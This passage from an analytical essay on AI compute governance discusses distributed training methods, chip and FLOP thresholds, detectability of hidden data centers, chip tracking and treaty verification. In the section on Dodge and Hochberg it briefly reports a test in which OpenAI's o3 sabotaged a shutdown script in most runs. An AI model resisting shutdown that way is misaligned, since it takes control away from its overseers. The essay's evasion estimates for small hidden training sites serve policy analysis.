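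Suppose a site with 16 H100s is training a model with 80 billion parameters, about the largest that fits in the permitted memory, and processes a million tokens in each step. A step takes about 30 seconds. A full set of changes in 16-bit numbers is 160 GB, which takes 21 minutes to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, so if the site sent one after each step, its chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. With DiLoCo, the site trains alone for 50 minutes between transfers. If it also shrinks the changes to 4-bit numbers, sending them takes about five minutes and receiving the combined result takes about five more. The site then loses roughly a sixth of its time to transfers, using a connection far slower than 25 gigabits per second.

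Eight such sites, with 128 H100s in total, could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half months. The chips would cost about $4 million at 2025 prices. The resulting model would be somewhat worse than one trained on a single cluster with the same FLOP, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

Researchers have reduced the traffic in other ways too. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes a newer version of DiLoCo that sends different parts of the model at different times, while the chips keep computing. Combined with 4-bit numbers, this needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods reduce communication a thousandfold or more.

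According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, though neither company has published the distances between them. These were large companies' own sites, presumably with very good connections between them, and a satellite could find each one. A frontier run therefore no longer has to be in one building, but these examples don't show that a violator could carry one out from rented offices.

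The evidence that training can work over slow connections comes from smaller experiments. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, describes DiLoCoX, a method whose developers used it to partly train a model with 107 billion parameters on 20 servers with eight A800 chips each. They believed it was the largest model anyone had trained this way. The servers weren't far apart, but the developers used software to limit the traffic between copies of the model to 1 gigabit per second. At that speed, DiLoCoX trained the model 357 times as fast as the standard method.

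DiLoCoX's developers called the loss of quality negligible, which seems generous. The model's error score was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. On the usual scale for such scores, this means it gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability on average. In a test on a smaller model, DiLoCoX scored 4.27 after 4,000 steps, much better than the 5.37 and 5.79 of two rival low-communication methods but worse than the 4.06 of ordinary training.

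The 20 servers had a combined speed of about 50 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each, which is far below MIRI's limit on speed for a single site. But at 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of a 107-billion-parameter model and the data structures used to train it needs about 1,700 GB of memory. No single server could have held that, and a site with that much memory would have exceeded MIRI's limit on memory. The experiment therefore supports the worry about medium-sized hidden sites better than the worry about 16-chip ones.

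MIRI added the memory limit because of this kind of training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* reviews published experiments and uses a simulator to extrapolate from them to larger networks than anyone has tried. It concludes that the memory limit closes the loophole. That may be too confident, because a developer can also split the model itself between sites. Epoch AI notes that the company Pluralis Research has experimented with this, and that splitting the model lets machines with little memory work on a model of any size. Slow connections make this difficult today, but a rule meant to last for decades shouldn't depend on it staying difficult.

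*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends several defenses that don't depend on the connection between sites, including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. These are ways to find the purchase of the chips or the people who run them. To operate a network of eight small sites, somebody has to buy 128 chips, rent the space and keep the machines running, and any of these can leave a record or a witness.

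A more ambitious defense would count all the operations in a run, wherever they took place. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a proposal in which a secure processor beside each chip attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The next chip adds its own receipt, so the finished model carries a total for the whole run. A simpler counter on each chip wouldn't do this, because a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stay under the chip's allowance. The secure processors would take several years to develop, and the system wouldn't cover existing chips that lack them.

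### The dispute over 16 chips

Some readers of MIRI's draft thought 16 chips was too low a limit. One calculated that 16 H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat the largest known training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing about 64 chips. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need 50 years to match the largest run.

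MIRI replied that its agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of that size, and that developers can now double their chips' speed by using 8-bit arithmetic. On those assumptions, 64 H100s reach the limit in six months instead of two years. The reader and MIRI therefore roughly agree on how fast chips are and disagree mainly about which runs are dangerous.

MIRI defends its low limit on training runs by comparing the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake. It also admits that each of its thresholds is a gamble. The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold assumes that nobody can build a superintelligence with methods that existed before the agreement. The 10²² FLOP threshold, where inspectors stop checking which methods a developer uses, assumes that nobody can do so even with methods discovered illegally afterwards.

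This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't settle how low the limits should be. One commenter thought that a superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 27 hours on one H100, and concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing limits that low. MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds are more practical to monitor, but says it gave this little weight. It concedes that a limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", though it thinks a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be discovered.

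One practical advantage of the rule is that it affects very few private individuals, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The notes to the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say that the threshold might have to fall to eight, the number in one standard server. With half as many chips, it would take twice as long to reach each limit on training runs.

The cluster limit would be hard to lower much further, but better algorithms may require it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the parties would have to cut the limit on runs from 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP after one year. A site with 16 H100s could then reach the new limit in four months. To make that take two years again, the parties would have to cut the cluster limit to fewer than three H100-equivalents, or about one B300. The cluster limit would then apply to single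 chips, and a year later it would cover some gaming cards.

### Sites too small to find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, unless the owner is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container and uses about as much power as an ordinary commercial customer, of which there are millions. According to the notes to the treaty, sites of 10,000 chips are likely easy to find, sites below 100 are potentially quite difficult to find, and it is unclear how hard it would be to find sites of 1,000.

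The next table shows what a hidden site could do, using MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization.

| H100s at the hidden site | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |

Miotti's ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is the 16-bit peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, almost exactly the size at which detection starts to fail. Other governments could therefore check much of that rule from outside. A site too small for them to find would need more than three years to train a forbidden model. Under MIRI's limits, a site just too small to find would need little more than a day to train a forbidden model. MIRI's rules would prevent a much larger number of dangerous models if everyone obeyed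 them, but satellites and electricity records would do very little to enforce them.

A 16-chip rule therefore has to rely on tracking chips after they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this can work at any threshold, because inspectors follow each chip individually and don't need to recognize a building. They see two weaknesses as the threshold falls. Thieves need to divert fewer chips in transit, and a secret factory becomes more feasible because its products could be simpler, though it would still be easier to find than a small data center.

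The Iran deal used the same approach. A small enrichment plant is also hard to find, so inspectors were to monitor Iran's production of centrifuge rotors for 20 years and its uranium concentrate for 25. To build a secret plant, Iran would have needed a secret source of both.

But a limit this low requires extremely accurate tracking. If inspectors lost track of one in every 10,000 of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the roughly 2,000 missing chips could fill more than 120 sites of 16 chips each. Gathered in one place, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. Breaking Miotti's ceiling would take about five times as many chips, all in one cluster.

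The chips that companies bought before tracking began are a bigger problem than losses from the new supply. Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to remain after the parties register their clusters, and ask only for "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent. That is hard to reconcile with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of roughly a million unaccounted-for chips. Many of those are probably in ordinary companies that would declare them if the law required it, but if even 1% stayed hidden, that would be about 10,000 chips.

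The draft gives the parties 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the limit. A hidden site with 100 H100s could finish a forbidden run in about that time. The notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest starting with the largest sites, with ten days to declare those above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. This would deal with the fastest clusters first but give the owners of small ones more time to move them.

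Untracked chips typically wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a register that began with gaps would become more complete if every new chip were recorded. Whether that happens soon enough depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

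## Choosing units for a particular aim

The aim of an agreement determines how many chips can go missing without undermining it. Within 12 days, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break MIRI's limit on new models, but it would barely affect a country's overall rate of AI progress. The table matches units to four aims that governments might have.

| Aim | Leading unit | Supporting units | Tolerable uncertainty | Sign of failure |
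|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of large runs | FLOP in one run | Chip register, chip-hours at declared sites | A few late or inaccurate declarations | A large run that comes to light only after it ends |
| Slowing the pace | Total stock of chips and its growth | Chip-hours spent on R&D | Hidden chips worth a small share of the declared stock | Models improving faster than agreed |
| Halting new frontier training | FLOP in one run, with a low limit | Cluster size, chip register, checks on what declared chips compute | Fewer hidden chips than a forbidden run needs | A model stronger than any that existed at the start |
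| Holding a rival back | Speed and memory of each chip sold | Total capacity sold or rented to the rival | Leaks much smaller than the shortage | The rival's total capacity catching up |

### Mutual warning

Two rivals that both expect to keep developing AI may still want notice of each other's largest training runs. The reference case in Daley's article in War on the Rocks is an agreement between the United States and China to give this notice. Each side would declare in advance any run above a set number of operations on covered chips, and let the other side monitor it. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the two didn't match.

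FLOP is the natural unit because the agreement concerns single runs, and a developer can estimate a run's total FLOP with confidence by the time the run starts. The chip register helps show who could have carried out an undeclared run.

Declaring a run doesn't stop it, so a developer has less to gain from cheating than it would under a ban. The parties can also tolerate fairly large errors in compute estimates. If estimates may be off by 30%, as the European Commission allows, an agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could ask developers to declare any run they expect to exceed 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At worst, that margin would lead to some unnecessary declarations.

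A high threshold also makes secret runs easier to catch. At 40% utilization, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and outsiders can find most sites of that size. It would reach 10²⁵ in only a month. But under a threshold of 10²⁶, governments would have had no warning of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the models that surprise governments keep coming from runs below the threshold, the agreement is failing despite full compliance.

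Daley worries that better monitoring could make the agreement less acceptable. A series of totals might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of chip outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store this data and analyze it years later with better AI.

The bargain also depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country thinks the first to build a much stronger system will stay ahead for good, it has little reason to give its rival advance notice.

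### Slowing the pace

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a detailed scenario for slowing AI down. It is meant as a recommendation, called Plan A, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers ("whitesites") that the other side can inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans, while researchers and AI systems work on safety.

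Alexander reports that the scenario's authors expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those authors, say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that their owners could declare. The scenario's analysis of covert projects, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that American officials do their job well. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the project.

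For 1.5 million to be within that range, the world would need more than 100 million H100-equivalents when the deal began, at least five times the 20.2 million that Epoch AI has counted. The 98.5% figure is also a forecast, and it is more optimistic than today's public count would justify. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate of a million unaccounted-for chips is about 5% of the current stock, though governments with sales records and inspectors could do much better than researchers using public sources.

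If the aim is only to slow the pace, missing 1.5% of the chips may be acceptable, because the declared stock would be more than 60 times as large as the missing one. Alexander says Plan A calculates that a secret project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. That estimate depends on the project not getting much better algorithms. Plan A therefore restricts algorithmic progress heavily but lets the stock of declared chips grow, on the reasoning that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

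The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the additional chips would be "dry tinder", because companies could quickly turn them to the restrained research if the agreement collapsed. With capacity doubling every year, companies would have 32 times as much after five years. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he would want the data centers built after the deal to be destroyed if it broke down. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes how the scenario puts Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia to make their destruction credible.

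A limit on chip supply would avoid the buildup. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant prefers limiting chips while algorithms keep improving, and guesses that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. It would also be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips but not algorithmic ideas. But hidden projects would benefit from every published improvement. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, 1.5 million hidden chips could do after one year what nine million could do at the start.

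Limiting growth in the chip stock is a more practical way to slow AI development than restricting what researchers can publish. Another participant favors publication restrictions because they expect researchers to discover an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. But these restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and both governments might learn of the algorithm and run it in secret. If efficiency improves faster than expected, the limits on chip growth should be lower.

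A government could start by limiting the chip-hours that domestic companies use for research. Rodriguez and Cox mention a rule that companies use 80% of their computing to serve customers and 20% for R&D. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, so it would have had to cut R&D computing by about 60% if its total stayed the same, or serve about four times as much customer demand to keep R&D unchanged. But a percentage doesn't cap total computing, and a company could disguise reinforcement learning as serving customers.

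In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe how the Institute for Progress would pace AI without capping hardware. The government would define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues want any intervention to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI. A tight cap on chips conflicts with that aim because it also restricts ordinary customers.

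The shift is hard to measure. A regulator could express it in chip-hours, but power readings can't show whether an experiment makes a model safer or more capable. The regulator would need the company's research records, and might still disagree with the company about what an experiment was for. This could work within one country, where officials can question staff and punish false reports. Rival countries would need better verification tools, which Fist and colleagues want the United States to help develop.

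They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so most of their recommendations are preparations. For example, they cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Such reports would help officials notice AI speeding up its own development before the effects appeared in products.

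### Halting new frontier training

Hidden chips that would be tolerable in a slowdown could defeat a halt, because a violator needs only enough chips for one run. Plan A's median estimate is 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, far fewer than the declared stock. At 40% utilization, these would finish the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days.

A FLOP limit defines what the halt forbids, but inspectors can enforce it only by controlling chips and clusters. MIRI's low thresholds require extremely accurate tracking. The hardwired pause would instead replace chips that can train models with chips that can't. If the parties keep existing models running on ordinary chips, inspectors must also confirm that those chips aren't training new models.

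*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on MIRI's website, describes one way to verify what a site computes. Network taps would capture the data moving between machines, and the site would commit to a record that it couldn't later alter. Inspectors would check random samples in a facility cut off from outside networks. They could use the evidence to identify every forward pass, the calculation a model performs to produce its output. They could then distinguish inference from training and confirm that the site ran only approved models.

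*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers to check the location of chips, if they had access. Remote checks would need mechanisms on the chips. Until inspectors can verify what the chips are doing, a strict halt would require either switching off many of them or accepting that some might be used for training.

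A new model clearly stronger than any on the register would be strong evidence that somebody had broken the halt, but not proof, because an old model can improve when its user lets it reason for longer. This evidence would also come too late to prevent the run. Enough missing chips or unexplained chip-hours to carry out a forbidden run would be a better warning, even if nobody had found the model.

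### Holding a rival back

Export controls are easier to write because the government imposing them can regulate its own companies. It can set a ceiling on each chip's TPP and memory bandwidth, check the chips before shipment and add up sales. It also has to count rented capacity, as the US rule on foreign data centers does, because otherwise a rival can rent the chips without importing them.

When the aim is to limit how many chips a country has, leaks matter roughly in proportion to their size. If controls would otherwise deny a country a million H100-equivalents and smugglers deliver 100,000, the country is still 900,000 short. But under MIRI's assumptions, the same 100,000 chips could break a halt in less than three hours.

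A unit that works for export controls may be unsuitable for a treaty. American officials can change a threshold whenever Nvidia designs a chip to fit under it, but treaty parties need a definition that one side can't change alone. A treaty would also have to count the chips a rival makes for itself and those the exporting country keeps, which export records leave out.

Export controls can also be openly unequal. The United States can cap its exporters' sales to China at half of their American sales, as its January 2026 rule does for each chip model, but China has little reason to accept such a ratio as a permanent limit on its total computing.

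A unit that sounds neutral can favor one side. A cap on power favors the country with more efficient chips, and a TPP cap favors the one whose chips run closer to their peak performance. At equal TPP, a country using Huawei's 910Cs would do about a quarter less computation than one using H100s. Negotiators would need to calculate how much each country could compute under equal ceilings before agreeing to them.

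### Whether arms control would help China cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States and its allies should deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise while developing AI as fast as possible, instead of relying on a treaty. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, because the Communist Party would protect Chinese companies while American law would hold American companies to the terms. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in models and hardware.

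Dodge and Hochberg say that neither GPU-hours nor electricity generation is open to inspections or ceilings. This is too strong, since inspectors can count chips and measure power, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of computing resources among the claims parties could verify. Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing when they say that the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see in the inventory. That rules out using chip counts to police particular uses of AI, but not using them to limit capacity.

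Their historical argument about enforcement is stronger. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. More accurate counting wouldn't have solved that problem. The parties to an AI agreement would need to decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond, as Daley's reference case requires, and then carry out the response.

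Dodge and Hochberg also cite leaks in today's controls. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These cases show how hard a halt would be to enforce, but they also weaken the case for denial. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of key technologies will last five to ten years, and think the longer end would require much stricter enforcement.

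Another limitation of denial is that keeping chips from China would not make American models safer. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Whether a treaty is worth its risks therefore depends partly on which the United States fears more, losing its lead or what its own companies might build.

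### Whether verification can produce a bargain

Friedman accepts that large data centers are easier to observe than ordinary software development, but argues that better measurement can't resolve the disagreement over who gains from an agreement. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which could make it unacceptable to the US government. The Chinese government would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

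Friedman also doubts supporters' claim that Plan A is "trustless". The parties would still have to trust the first chip declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Much of the verification technology doesn't exist yet, although in the scenario it covers about 99% of the world's AI computing within roughly three years. According to Friedman, the scenario's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

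*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Plan A has no settled procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In one episode, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a method that lets AI systems keep learning after their release, and the two presidents end up bargaining and threatening each other. Each country could cripple the other's computing, but they would have no agreed way to resolve a dispute first. In nuclear deterrence, radar can show that missiles are on their way, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous advance in AI has occurred.

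Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely structured deal with transparency would be much better than today's race, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. That is a fair defense of Plan A as a goal, but a government would need the procedure before putting its data centers within a rival's reach.

Friedman would start with smaller commitments, such as reciprocal notifications, access to declared civilian clusters and conditional relief from export controls. The mutual-warning agreement fits this approach because it doesn't require the parties to agree on a permanent balance of computing power, and either can withdraw without having scrapped its chips. The parties could use the first few years to find out whether their counts match.

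### Controls on general-purpose chips

Some critics fear that controls on AI chips would give governments too much power. Governments can monitor uranium without monitoring everyone who uses nuclear power, but AI chips are general-purpose tools, so close control over their use could extend to every business and private conversation that depends on them. Whoever ran the system could also use it to keep political power.

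Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A mainly regulates chip factories, large buyers and data centers. He compares the rules to those for controlled medicines, whose makers and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections. He guesses that the chip industry would go from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and that chip prices would rise by a few percent. Ordinary phones and laptops would be exempt at first, because training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and laptops in the world.

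The comparison works well for a chip register but less well for remote shutdown. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips remotely, whereas no foreign government can shut down an American drug factory. Alexander also acknowledges that Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, and that a government might adopt this ban without the requirement to publish algorithms, which is meant to spread power more widely.

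*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the privacy concern that, under Plan A, monitors could read the data passing through most AI systems. The scenario would allow up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that keep no user data, 100 million for services with a weaker form of that protection, and 100 billion for services with none. If the world reached all three caps, about 99.9% of capacity would have no such protection. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work with a much larger protected share and without the ban on open-weight models.

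The risk to privacy depends heavily on the unit. Inspectors who only count chips learn nothing about the people who use them, but inspectors who verify that a data center runs only approved models may need access to records of what it computes, including customers' questions. A halt that leaves commercial AI running is therefore likely to need stronger privacy protections than a cap on the total number of chips.
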